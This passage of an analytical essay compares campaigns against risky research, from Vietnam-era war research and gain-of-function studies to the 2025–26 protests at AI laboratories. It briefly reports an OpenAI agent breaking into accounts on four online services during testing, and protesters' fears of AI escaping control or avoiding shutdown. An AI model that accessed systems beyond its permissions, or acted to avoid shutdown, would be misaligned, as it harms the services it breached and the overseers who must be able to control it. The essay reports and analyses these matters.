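Selection may explain still more. Someone with a strong objection to nuclear weapons is unlikely to apply to a plant that assembles them, so Matthiesen was speaking mostly to people who had already decided that the work was acceptable. Secrecy complicates this a little, since for years Pantex employees told even their families that they made soap. So does Hagelstein's case, since he was only 20 when he went to Livermore with medicine in mind. Google, by contrast, had recruited people to build search engines and email, and many of them had never agreed to work on drones. A moral appeal has its best chance when an employer changes what it asks of its staff, because the staff then includes people who would not have taken a job doing the new work.

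Resignations can also weaken later protests inside a company. If the dozen employees who left Google were among its firmest objectors, fewer such people remained to organise the next campaign against a military contract. Campaigners who urge employees to quit may therefore gain a witness who can speak freely in public but lose someone who could have refused an order or started another petition.

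## Which framing changed policy

When an employee resigns, the laboratory can usually hire someone else. A change of policy binds everyone, including staff whom no campaign has persuaded, so campaigners tend to treat it as the real prize. But they use the word "victory" for at least four different results:

- abolition, when the work stops and nobody takes it up elsewhere
- safeguards, when the work continues under stricter rules
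- relocation, when another institution or town takes the work over
- delay, when the same work goes ahead later

When a university announces that it is giving up a project, protesters may have to wait a year to learn whether the work has been abolished or has moved elsewhere with its staff and money. Delay can achieve more than it appears to, because a project can become unaffordable in the meantime, as the University of Cambridge's primate laboratory did.

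### War research at MIT and Stanford

During the Vietnam War, students at Stanford University and MIT campaigned to end military research there. They won policy changes within months, but most of the research continued.

Stanford's engineers did secret work for the armed services on campus. The university also owned the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), an off-campus contract research organisation that held $28.7 million in military contracts in 1969, while the university itself held $16.4 million. According to Leslie (1993), in *The Cold War and American Science*, the first protest, in May 1966, was about secrecy. Fifty students and professors picketed after the administration admitted that its electronics laboratories had been running a study for the CIA for eight years. They thought secret contracts violated academic freedom. The engineer Frederick Terman replied that academic freedom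 included a professor's freedom to take such contracts. A faculty committee spent a year on the question and largely sided with him.

By 1967 radical students were accusing the trustees of complicity in war crimes. One of their demands, preserved by the campaign's veterans at A3M Reunion, was that Stanford and SRI "immediately halt all military and economic projects and operations concerned with Southeast Asia". Some of these students might have stopped protesting if the war had ended, but no improvement in how the laboratories operated would have satisfied them.

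On 3 April 1969 the antiwar groups met and agreed to demand an end to all classified research at Stanford and SRI, and to all work on chemical warfare and counterinsurgency, classified or not. Six days later they occupied the Applied Electronics Laboratory. They opened a child care centre in one room and a bookshop in another, and used the laboratory's print shop to publish exposés of its research. They stayed for nine days, until Stanford's president threatened to suspend them. At a rally on 18 April, about 8,000 people voted overwhelmingly to commend them for drawing attention to the research.

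The academic senate effectively banned classified research from campus on 24 April. The sit-in plainly hastened the ban, but the senators had adopted the 1966 complaint about secrecy, which appealed to a value the university already claimed to hold. They had not decided that weapons research was wrong, and unclassified military work could continue. That autumn, a group of graduate students began compiling a file of about a hundred Defense Department contracts on campus.

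SRI was a harder problem. A committee of professors and students recommended that Stanford let SRI buy its independence, with covenants against "morally offensive" research, such as work on chemical weapons. A radical minority wanted Stanford to keep SRI and convert it to better purposes, because a sale would leave the military work untouched. SRI's employees disliked both ideas, and many wanted to break away from Stanford. On 13 May the trustees announced that they would give up SRI without restrictions. Students blockaded one of SRI's offices, and police drove them back to campus with clubs and tear gas.

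By the autumn one of the university's military laboratories had closed, and 25 of its staff had moved to SRI with $800,000 in contracts. The campaign had helped move war research from a university, where students could occupy the building, to an independent company, where they had no standing.

At MIT the main target was the Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed guidance systems for the Polaris and Poseidon nuclear missiles. Its founder, Charles Stark Draper, still ran it. Students in the Science Action Coordinating Committee planned a research strike for 4 March 1969. According to a review on Bunk, a separate faculty group, the Union of Concerned Scientists, greatly weakened the strike by persuading the administration to endorse a day of reflection instead. According to a course guide from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019), the student committee also called on MIT to change its relationship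 with its military laboratories and proposed divestment as one option.

A study group appointed by MIT preferred to keep the laboratories and shift them towards domestic and social problems. The Harvard Crimson (1969) reported that in October the president, Howard Johnson, told the faculty that MIT would not renew the Polaris and Poseidon contract. *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* (The Harvard Crimson, 1969) reported that Draper, who had challenged the new policy, had already retired as director.

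The November Action Coalition, a more radical group, didn't believe any of this. It obtained a memo by Draper's successor, Charles Miller, about a $1 million grant for converting the laboratories, and claimed it proved the plans were "nothing but a fraud". Sternhell (1969) reported in *M. I. T. Labs to Continue War Research, Says NAC* that Miller called this reading totally wrong. Early one morning in November, 375 demonstrators tried to block the laboratory's five entrances. Sternhell (1969) reported in *Police Rout NAC Pickets In Protest at M. I. T. Lab* that several hundred police in riot gear cleared them away and made one arrest.

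The radicals were right that conversion would not happen. In 1970 MIT announced that it would divest the laboratory, which was one of the things the student committee had asked for. The laboratory became independent in 1973 under Draper's name and went on to design guidance systems for the navy's Trident missile.

Both universities chose relocation for much the same reason. Campaigners had accused them of complicity, and an institution can answer that charge by cutting its ties with the work. Relocation also let the researchers keep their jobs and the Pentagon keep its contractors. Google made a similar choice in 2018 when it gave up Project Maven, which other companies took over.

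### Dangerous pathogens

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The policy dispute is about experiments that could make a germ spread more easily or cause worse disease. Supporters say the work helps scientists anticipate how viruses will change and prepare vaccines, while critics fear accidents and misuse of published results.

The dispute began in 2011 over two studies, funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), on the spread of H5N1 bird flu through the air. The virus had killed an estimated 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but it did not pass easily from person to person. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) attributes the government's later action to these studies and to a series of unrelated accidents in federal laboratories. In 2014 the Centers for Disease Control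 and Prevention had safety lapses with anthrax and bird flu, and smallpox samples turned up in a Food and Drug Administration building.

That July, 18 researchers and public health experts formed the Cambridge Working Group. Most were laboratory scientists or epidemiologists, according to CIDRAP's *Experts call for risk-benefit talks on lab-modified pathogens*, and the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch organised them. In their statement (Cambridge Working Group, 2014), they pointed out that American laboratories averaged more than two incidents a week with regulated pathogens. They wanted a halt to the creation of new potential pandemic germs until the risks and benefits had been properly assessed. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that such assessments are unreliable because the benefits of this research are often unexpected and take years to appear, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists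 voice support for research on dangerous pathogens*.

Three months later the White House paused federal funding for selected experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause affected 18 projects and contracts, seven of which later received exemptions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). In January 2017 the White House published guidance on how agencies should review such work, and agencies could fund it again once they had set up a review. The Department of Health and Human Services set one up that December, but no other agency did. The warning had led to a delay and then safeguards, as it had with recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts, forty years earlier.

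Street protest had almost nothing to do with the policy change. The Congressional Research Service describes public engagement with the issue as limited. The critics were experts in the field, and they asked for a step the White House could take quickly by withholding money. Boston's residents, who feared a similar accident, spent years in court and won a better study.

The COVID-19 pandemic made the subject partisan. In December 2024 the Republican majority on a House subcommittee concluded that the virus had probably come from a laboratory or research accident, while the Democrats thought a natural origin was still plausible. The Biden administration had written stricter review rules, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May the Trump White House issued an executive order to revise or replace those rules within 120 days and, in the meantime, to end or suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function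 research (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025).

NIH stopped accepting applications for such work two days later and then reviewed its existing grants. It suspended more than 40, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis, according to the Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on the disease. An NIH official flagged another 172 for possible suspension. The White House missed its own deadline for the new policy (Reason, 2025) and finished it more than ten months late.

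The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bars federal agencies from funding any experiment that could cause serious harm to society and that aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a germ more transmissible, changing which species it infects or helping it resist treatment. If an experiment might meet this definition, an independent board must review it first. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

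The policy is risk-based, although the officials who wrote it declared that such research should not go ahead "in any circumstance", which sounds like a moral prohibition. The second condition is almost the safety test written into law, because an experiment would fall outside the ban if a scientist could show that it was incapable of doing serious harm. The policy is the best evidence in this record that a warning of danger can lead to a ban, not just safeguards.

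The policy still falls short of abolition because the ban covers only federal money. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. Purely computational work is also mostly exempt. The policy is unfinished, too. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) put every flagged project on hold until the agency could write its own requirements, which were due in mid-November. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* was still advising institutions to watch for that guidance.

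Scientists disagree about the result. Allen Segal, chief strategy officer of the American Society for Microbiology, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training rather than prohibit research that could prevent illness (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Some scientists who favour tighter rules worry that the vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

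The critics' argument had changed little since 2014, when it led to a pause and then a review process. By 2025 millions of people had died in a pandemic that many Americans blamed on a laboratory, and a new administration was hostile to the scientific agencies. Those changes explain the ban better than any improvement in how the critics argued. But the critics had already given the administration a category of research to prohibit and a reason to prohibit it.

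### The plans to use fewer animals

In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration published a roadmap for reducing animal tests of drug safety, beginning with tests of monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made versions of immune system proteins. It hoped to make animal studies the exception within three to five years. The same month, the National Institutes of Health announced that it would set up an office to promote research methods that don't use animals. The British government published a strategy in November with target dates for replacing particular tests, including skin irritation tests and the testing of Botox on mice. None of the three set a date for ending animal research.

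Campaigners and officials gave many of the same reasons for these plans, but in a different order. Anti-vivisection groups started with cruelty and later added that animal tests mislead doctors and waste money. The FDA's leaders started with safer drugs, faster approval and lower costs, and presented sparing animals as a further benefit. Much of their case resembled White Coat Waste's. British ministers spoke more about suffering, but they too promised to replace a test only when the alternative was safe and effective.

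The order determines how fast officials have to move. Someone who thinks an experiment is wrong has a reason to stop it today, whereas someone who wants better science can wait until scientists have shown that a substitute works, which could take a long time. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Challenges and Opportunities in Communicating About Research Activities Involving Animals* (2024), Lisa Hara Levin of the firm Coridea explained that the new methods also have problems with reproducibility and with predicting what happens in people. Scientists need rigorous comparisons before they can replace animals fully, and some of those comparisons use animals.

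Nobody publishes a full count of laboratory animals in the United States, so it is hard to tell how much has changed. The Animal Welfare Act doesn't cover the mice, rats and fish in most laboratories. In September 2026, 17 months after announcing its plan, NIH asked institutions whether they could feasibly report their numbers every year, by species and level of pain. Comments are due on 21 December, according to Harvard Medical School. If NIH goes ahead, campaigners will be able to check its promise for the first time, but they will have no earlier figures for comparison.

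Protesters can claim some credit for the goal. They kept animal testing in the news for fifty years, and some of the money for alternatives came from companies that Henry Spira had embarrassed. But better computer models and human cell cultures gave regulators a reason to act even if they disagreed with Spira, and drug companies wanted cheaper tests anyway.

### What each framing tends to win

Risk-based campaigns have mostly won delays and safeguards. An official who takes a warning seriously will usually want to study the danger, which takes time, and then write rules to reduce it. Officials ban the research only if they come to believe that no precaution is good enough. The collider's opponents never convinced a judge of this, and Cambridge's review board decided that precautions were enough.

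Moral objections have had more varied results. They worked best against small projects that an institution could give up, such as the museum's cat experiments, and achieved very little against an institution's main work, as at Livermore. They also led Congress to amend the Animal Welfare Act in 1985 to require committees to oversee experiments and researchers to limit animals' pain. These rules did not end animal experiments, as abolitionists wanted, but they probably helped some of the animals.

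When people who share a moral objection to research control its funding, they can impose a ban without citing an accident. Since January 2026, NIH has refused to fund any research that uses fetal tissue from elective abortions, according to Harvard Medical School. Many opponents of abortion would reject that research however safe or useful it was. No campaign against nuclear weapons design has ever had allies with comparable control over funding.

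Either framing can lead to relocation. People in Davis wanted the biolab out of their town, and students at Stanford wanted war research out of their university. Each group was addressing an authority that controlled only one place. Even if Stanford's trustees had agreed with the students, they could not have stopped the Pentagon from hiring the same engineers elsewhere. A funder of a whole field can do much more, which is why the rules on pathogens reach hundreds of laboratories. Whom protesters address therefore seems to predict the result at least as well as how they frame their objection. The two are connected, though, because protesters naturally take a charge of complicity to the institution they accuse and a warning about a pandemic to a government.

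### The campaigns compared

In the table, "none" means the campaign achieved none of the four results. The last column gives the strongest explanation of the outcome that doesn't depend on the framing.

| Campaign | Framing | Demand | Result | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 1966–70 | Moral objection | End war research | Relocation; classified work banned on campus | SRI's staff wanted independence |
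| MIT, 1969–73 | Moral objection | End war research | Relocation | Separation suited the laboratory and the Pentagon |
| Rocky Flats, 1970–93 | Both | Close or convert the plant | Production ended; some work relocated | The FBI raid and the end of the Cold War |
| Museum cat experiments, 1976–77 | Moral objection, with waste | Close the department | Abolition at one museum | The lead scientist was about to retire |
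| Recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976–77 | Accident risk | Moratorium or ban | Delay, then safeguards | The mayor's feud with Harvard |
| National Academy of Sciences forum, 1977 | Moral objection | Confront the ethics of altering life | None; an official report in 1982 | Religious leaders' letter prompted the report |
| Draize test, from 1980 | Moral objection | Money for alternatives | None at first; Revlon and Avon paid | The request cost Revlon very little |
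| Pantex appeal, 1981 | Moral objection | Workers should resign | None; one reported resignation | Good wages and few other jobs |
| Livermore blockades, from 1982 | Moral objection | Stop designing nuclear weapons | None | Only Washington could agree |
| Star Wars pledge, 1985–86 | Use risk | Refuse the research money | None; about 6,500 signatures | Many signers would never have applied |
| Huntingdon Life Sciences, 1999–2014 | Moral objection | Close the company | None; over 250 firms cut ties | Threats drove firms away; the state kept it open |
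| Davis biolab, 2003 | Accident risk | Keep it out of town | Relocation; the grants went elsewhere | Only two applicants could win |
| Boston biolab, 2003–18 | Accident risk and recklessness | Keep the deadliest germs out | Delay and a further safety review | A favourable state law |
| Cambridge primate laboratory, to 2004 | Moral objection | Abandon the project | Abolition of the project | Rising costs and a university deficit |
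| Oxford animal laboratory, from 2004 | Moral objection | Stop building | Delay; building stopped for about 16 months | Threats against builders |
| Large Hadron Collider lawsuits, from 2008 | Accident risk | Stop it or limit its energy | None | Several courts lacked authority over CERN |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014–26 | Accident and use risk | Halt the riskiest experiments | Delay, safeguards, then a federal funding ban | The pandemic and a change of government |
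| Project Maven, 2018 | Moral objection | Google should leave the contract | Relocation to other contractors | The contract was tiny and staff were hard to replace |
| Fort Collins bat laboratory, from 2023 | Accident risk, with cruelty and waste | Halt construction | None by 2025 | Federal backing for the project |
| Animal-testing plans, 2025–26 | Moral objection, with bad science and waste | End animal tests | Promised reductions | Better substitutes and cheaper drug development |
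| Ridglan Farms, 2026 | Moral objection | Free the dogs and close the site | Abolition at one site | An earlier deal to avoid prosecution |

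## How protesters at AI laboratories argue

Since 2025, protesters have marched, fasted and blocked doors outside three of the leading AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most of them fear that frontier models, the most capable AI systems, will escape human control and could kill everyone. Climate groups and unions have organised other protests about jobs, drinking water, surveillance and money in politics. All of these protesters could use a slogan such as "Stop AI", so their demands are a better guide to their framing.

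### Hunger strikes and a conditional promise

In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that he delivered a letter asking the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop developing frontier AI. He inspired Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, to fast outside Google DeepMind in London. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* (Davis, 2026) reports that the London strike ended first and that Reichstadter's lasted 30 days.

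Reichstadter wrote a letter asking Anthropic to stop. The London protesters asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, to promise publicly to stop if every other laboratory did. Trazzi's group, Stop The AI Race (2026), calls this a conditional pause and wants independent auditors to check that everyone complies.

On 21 March 2026 the group took the same demand to San Francisco, where nearly 200 people marched from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to Elon Musk's xAI. Futurism reported that Trazzi told reporters that AI that can automate AI research and improve itself could cause human extinction. Signs included "Your safety plan will fail", according to exchange4media's *‘Stop the AI Race’*.

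A second march, on 11 July, went from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hunter (2026) put the crowd in the hundreds in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*. Trazzi wrote in *Michael Trazzi's quick takes* that thirteen groups planned to take part. He also passed on the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the participants came from AI safety circles and half from "random anti-data-center-type groups".

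The demand for a conditional pause united this crowd much as the demand for conversion once united protesters at Rocky Flats. The writer Robin Sloan, who marched in July, would have stayed away from a protest with the message "AI BAD", but was drawn to a demand that companies "could conceivably" meet (Sloan, 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*). A chief executive who makes the promise gives up very little at first, because no company has to stop until they all agree to. Henry Spira also liked small requests, but his led to small concessions, whereas this one would halt all frontier AI development if every company accepted it.

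### Banning self-improvement

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. That morning a campaign called Ban RSI rallied outside the company's headquarters against recursive self-improvement (RSI), the use of AI to build more capable AI, which in turn builds AI more capable still. Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, counted more than 100 people over the day, while AFP's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026) put the number at around a hundred. By mid-afternoon most of the crowd had gone, and police had arrested four people, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors.

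The Ban RSI campaign would forbid large companies to use any AI more powerful than today's for AI research, according to its *Sacramento rally, Monday, Dec 7*. Each stronger model would need safeguards to stop it from doing such research, even inside the company that built it. Testers would then try to get around the safeguards. Companies could still use stronger models to monitor AI and study its safety, as long as the work clearly didn't make AI more powerful.

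The campaign expects that progress under these rules would continue at its present pace but stop accelerating. It would prefer a full, coordinated pause and calls the ban a bare minimum. It also wants a pause before AI surpasses human beings "if alignment remains poorly understood", where alignment means making AI systems do what people intend. This condition makes the framing risk-based, because the case for stopping weakens as scientists understand alignment better. An abolitionist at Ridglan Farms would not have accepted an equivalent condition about the dogs.

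### Eight ways to end a fast

Elliot Callender, 22, started a hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November. He was on his tenth day on 2 December, according to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026). A second protester, Sky Parker, joined him for a planned four-day fast. On Thanksgiving, several people sat with him at a table set with empty plates.

Callender told Anthropic to "stop doing RSI". He also listed eight conditions, and TechSpot reports that any one of them would end the strike:

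1. Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products.
2. Anthropic stops all AI research, development and training, and puts at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty.
3. Governments ratify a treaty that halts further AI research, development and training.
4. California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt RSI in the United States.
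5. Callender decides that his time would be better spent on something else, such as improving human cognition.
6. Someone produces a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions.
7. Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours.
8. His health deteriorates past limits he has set.

The list includes a new framework for understanding agents, which comes close to proof that AI is safe, presumably because it would make AI systems easier to predict and control. Proof itself is not on the list. The strike is risk-based, and unusually calculating for an act that looks like moral witness. The striker would stop if a better use of their time came up, whereas a Christian kneeling at the Livermore gate probably would not have left for that reason.

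The warning is the easiest condition to meet and would leave the research unchanged. Callender wants it to explain why acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown might be useful to AI systems with very different goals. Anthropic has already told investors about concerns that advanced AI could threaten humanity, so he is asking the company to tell its customers something similar. If it did, he would then make the same demand of OpenAI.

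### Jobs, water and senators

On 10 August 2026 more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of the Washington building where OpenAI has a lobbying office. Their banner read "Stop Stealing Our Future", and some held signs reading "OpenAI bought my Senator". After two hours police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*. The organisers were the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, and QuitGPT, which campaigns against OpenAI's products. One student, Raya Gupta, was worried about whether there would be jobs after college or clean drinking water, and whether ordinary people would keep any political power.

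The coalition behind the walkout of 20 October was broader. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions had founded Irreplaceable, which organised the walkout, that August. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports rallies in 50 American cities and on college campuses, but only about two dozen people at OpenAI's office in San Francisco. The protesters wanted a freeze on AI development so that the public and Congress could set rules first. Their signs read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". An organiser from Stop the AI Race, which warns of human extinction, also spoke.

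Protesters against AI companies don't always predict the same harm. While Ban RSI rallied in San Francisco on 19 November, other groups protested outside the Nasdaq stock exchange in New York. James Inniss of New York Communities for Change said that Anthropic threatened people "not Terminator-Skynet-style, even though that might be true, but pension fund-style" (Hendrix, 2026, *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say*). Inniss feared that AI companies would disappoint their investors and wipe out people's pensions, whereas Ban RSI fears that the technology will work far too well. Both can support a freeze, but a stock market crash would confirm Inniss's warning and might make Ban RSI's look foolish.

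PauseAI, a network that campaigns for a temporary halt to frontier AI, has welcomed protesters with different concerns. At a march in London in February 2026, its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd that their concerns included "safety, ethics, labor, democracy, art, human dignity", according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. The march ended with small groups discussing their fears about AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that connecting different concerns is good strategy, because voters already worry about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance, and each of these worries leads naturally to the larger question of whether people will keep control.

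### Objections to the customer

Moral objections to AI companies are mostly about who buys the product. At the Nasdaq protest, Kenny Moll, an activist with QuitGPT and the Sunrise Movement, accused AI companies of "working hand in hand with fascist governments". Someone who objects to military or immigration-enforcement contracts on these grounds would not be reassured that the software made no mistakes, since reliable software would, if anything, make the complicity worse.

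But this objection condemns a use of AI, not necessarily the research. The Google employees who opposed Project Maven wanted their company out of one Pentagon contract, and many were presumably happy to keep building AI for other purposes. A company could satisfy such protesters by dropping a customer, but that would not reassure someone who fears that its next model will escape. No similar compromise would have satisfied antivivisectionists, because they objected to the experiment itself, whoever paid for it.

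The main protests compare as follows. The demands determine the classification, although the people in each crowd had other reasons too.

| Date | Protest | Turnout and arrests | Main demand | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Hunger strikes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind | A few people; the longest fast lasted 30 days | Stop, or promise to stop if others do | Risk |
| 21 March 2026 | March to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | Nearly 200 | Conditional pause | Risk |
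| 11 July 2026 | March to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Hundreds | Conditional pause | Risk |
| 10 August 2026 | Occupation at OpenAI's Washington office | Over 30; 13 arrests | Politicians should "Dump Big Tech" | Mixed |
| 20 October 2026 | Irreplaceable walkout | 50 cities; about two dozen at OpenAI | Freeze AI until Congress sets rules | Mixed |
| 19 November 2026 | Ban RSI rally at Anthropic, then a blockade of its doors | About 100 or more; four arrests | Ban RSI | Risk |
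| 19 November 2026 | Protest at Nasdaq, New York | At least one arrest | Freeze AI; no bailout | Mixed |
| From 23 November 2026 | Callender's hunger strike at Anthropic | One person, with others joining briefly | Stop RSI, or meet one of his other conditions | Risk |

### Gambling with other people's lives

In at least three of the five risk-based protests in the table, a striker or organiser also explicitly accused the laboratories of doing wrong by acting recklessly. Reichstadter told Futurism that the companies had no right to do what they were doing, "which is consciously endangering my life, my family's life, all of our lives". Stop The AI Race wrote of the competition between laboratories, "This is reckless, and everyone knows it." Ban RSI's *Their IPO. Our lives* said that Anthropic was "getting rich gambling with our lives".

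*Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, a LessWrong post by Raemon (2026), called Anthropic's work "extremely reckless" and blamed the company for pushing OpenAI towards recursive self-improvement (RSI) as well. Around the time of the London march, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told PauseAI (2026) that building superintelligence would be like "playing Russian roulette with everyone on the planet". He said most experts put the chance of extinction between 10 and 50 per cent if companies succeed. That range includes the roughly 17 per cent chance of dying in one turn of Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver.

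This charge puts the AI protests between the two older types of campaign. Like the pickets outside the American Museum of Natural History, the protesters can identify a culprit and victims, and they can call a chief executive's conduct shameful as well as unwise. But that judgment depends on a factual claim, as it did in Cambridge, Massachusetts. If the danger were not real, the people Reichstadter fasted against for 30 days would have endangered nobody.

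Residents of a town could in principle consent to a laboratory by voting, but nobody can hold a vote for everyone an escaped AI might kill. Callender's warning label would tell people about the danger, but unlike smokers who quit after reading a cigarette warning, people who stopped using Claude would be no safer. The label would mainly give them a reason to complain to their government.

The companies' best defence is competition. According to Stop The AI Race, Amodei argues that slowing down is impossible while "geopolitical adversaries" are developing the same technology about as quickly. If stopping alone would leave the danger unchanged, a company has a slightly better excuse for continuing than it would without rivals. The conditional pause tests that excuse, because a company that races only because others do should be willing to promise to stop when they stop. A sincere executive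 could still hesitate, since a rival might make the same promise and cheat, so the demand includes auditors.

### Which objections would survive

Suppose that someone proved AI safe. The result depends on what the proof covers.

A proof that AI systems could never escape human control would answer most of the objections that Ban RSI and the hunger strikers raise. They might still worry that a government or a criminal would use an obedient system to do terrible harm, but if a proof ruled that out too, many would probably stop protesting. One PauseAI supporter, replying to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, insisted that the group is "anti-AGI" and not anti-AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can match people at most tasks. PauseAI describes many of its members as techno-optimists who were excited about AI until they concluded that it might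 be an existential risk.

Proof that AI can be controlled would not remove Gupta's fear about jobs and might increase it, because an employer can replace more workers with a system that never misbehaves. The fear is still about consequences, since someone who would accept AI if everyone kept a decent income is not saying that the research is wrong in itself. The complaint about water is also about consequences, and it is simpler to answer because engineers could in principle cool data centres without using drinking water.

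The slogans "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "OpenAI bought my Senator" are about who makes decisions about AI. The objection would hold even if AI were proved safe, because a senator who takes a company's money in return for favours is corrupt even if the company makes something harmless. Nor does it depend on condemning the research, and a vote in Congress free of the companies' money might satisfy the people who carry these slogans. Sloan's argument in July was partly of this kind. Sloan wrote that even if the danger is smaller than the most worried marchers think, a pause would show that people can make choices about powerful technology instead of leaving them to the market.

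The remaining items on Fournes's list, art and human dignity, are grounds for moral objections to the technology itself. A painter who thinks it degrading to hand creative work to a machine has no reason to change position if the machine proves safe, and neither does someone who thinks it wrong to build a rival to human beings at all. Some protesters in London raised these objections, but none of the protests in the table based its main demand on them.

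### A danger that everyone shares and nobody has seen

Like the people who sued over the Large Hadron Collider, AI protesters fear a global disaster that no particular town or court has an obvious duty to prevent, but they have still appealed to city and state authorities. After the July march, Trazzi announced that another would go to San Francisco's City Hall to ask the mayor and the board of supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause in the city. Callender wants California's governor to call a special legislative session, and Ban RSI planned a rally at the State Capitol in Sacramento for 7 December.

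San Francisco could copy Cambridge's 1976 moratorium, but it would be less useful against the danger from AI. Cambridge residents mostly feared that bacteria would escape from a building in their own city, and moving the work to Belmont would have put some distance between them and the bacteria. Moving AI development to another city, or to China, would leave San Franciscans exposed to the same systems. Ban RSI responds to questions about China by saying that somebody has to take the first step, or everyone will wait for everyone else. It also argues that Chinese developers can easily steal American advances, and that a slower pace would therefore give companies time to secure their systems.

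The protesters also lack a powerful image. Campaigners against animal experiments could show a caged dog, and opponents of nuclear power could point to Three Mile Island. The closest thing to a laboratory leak so far came in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into accounts on four online services, including Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to Fortune (2026). This was an accident under the definition of accident risk, and it alarmed people inside the companies. Callender wants his warning label to mention it, but the incident is hard to show on a poster or explain to a passer-by.

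Hunger strikes may partly make up for this, because newspapers can photograph a fasting protester and report how many days the fast has lasted. However, the suffering is the protester's own and is not evidence of how likely the danger is. Several outlets covered Reichstadter's strike, at least.

### When the company agrees with the protester

In most earlier disputes about danger, including those over the collider and the Fort Collins bats, campaigners said the work was dangerous and the laboratory's experts said it wasn't. AI companies can't easily deny the danger, because the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman also said in 2023 that the bad case was "lights out for all of us".

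Anthropic also had to describe its risks to investors, and Ban RSI built its rally around the resulting prospectus, so the protesters hardly needed their own scientist to describe the dangers. A calendar invitation asked people to bring a sign reading "PAGE 32". On that page Anthropic wrote that people, including some within the company, had raised concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It added that these risks would grow as AI took over more AI research. On another page it told investors that each version of Claude helps to build the next, and called this one of its most significant advantages.

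An admission of this kind makes the charge of recklessness more serious. A virologist who believes a laboratory is safe may be mistaken, even careless, but isn't knowingly risking anyone's life. Reichstadter's accusation includes the word "consciously", which matters because a company that describes a possible catastrophe to its investors and then carries on can't claim it was unaware of the risk.

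The prospectus is limited evidence of danger, though. Companies going public list what could go wrong partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and a statement that people have raised concerns doesn't show how likely the harm is. Other people in the industry don't accept the warnings. Davis reports that prominent accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, accused Anthropic of being disingenuous about safety after it said that its technology had passed a threshold requiring precautions against RSI. So the public still sees experts disagree, even though many of the people building the technology are worried.

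A company that agrees AI is dangerous can also present itself as the responsible party. Its leaders can argue that if somebody is going to build these systems, it should be people who take the risk seriously. Raemon rejects this argument. Raemon believes that Amodei sincerely regards loss of control as a real but manageable danger, and that Anthropic's staff know that making AI safe is hard. The dispute is over whether it is so hard that the company's whole plan is "fundamentally unworkable". Raemon tells employees that they need a very strong reason to continue their ordinary work when they could be arguing with their managers or lobbying politicians for a ban. David Parnas reasoned similarly about missile defence in 1985, when he decided that no amount of care would make the software trustworthy.

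The other argument is over who should slow down first. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the leaders of the AI companies were coming to agree by July 2026 that a slowdown might be necessary, but thought that no company could slow down alone. The Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, wrote that if there were a way to verify that others had stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause". Sloan thought this captured the spirit of the marchers' demand. Trazzi objected to the word "expect", because a company that expects to pause has not committed to pausing.

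An AI company that says it expects to pause if its competitors do is unusually close to the protesters' position. Huntingdon Life Sciences never published a statement that it expected to stop testing on animals if its competitors did. The remaining gap may be harder to close than it looks, because a promise to pause is of little use until somebody can check rivals' computers, including those in China, and the companies are waiting for governments to arrange that.

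### PauseAI, Stop AI and the law

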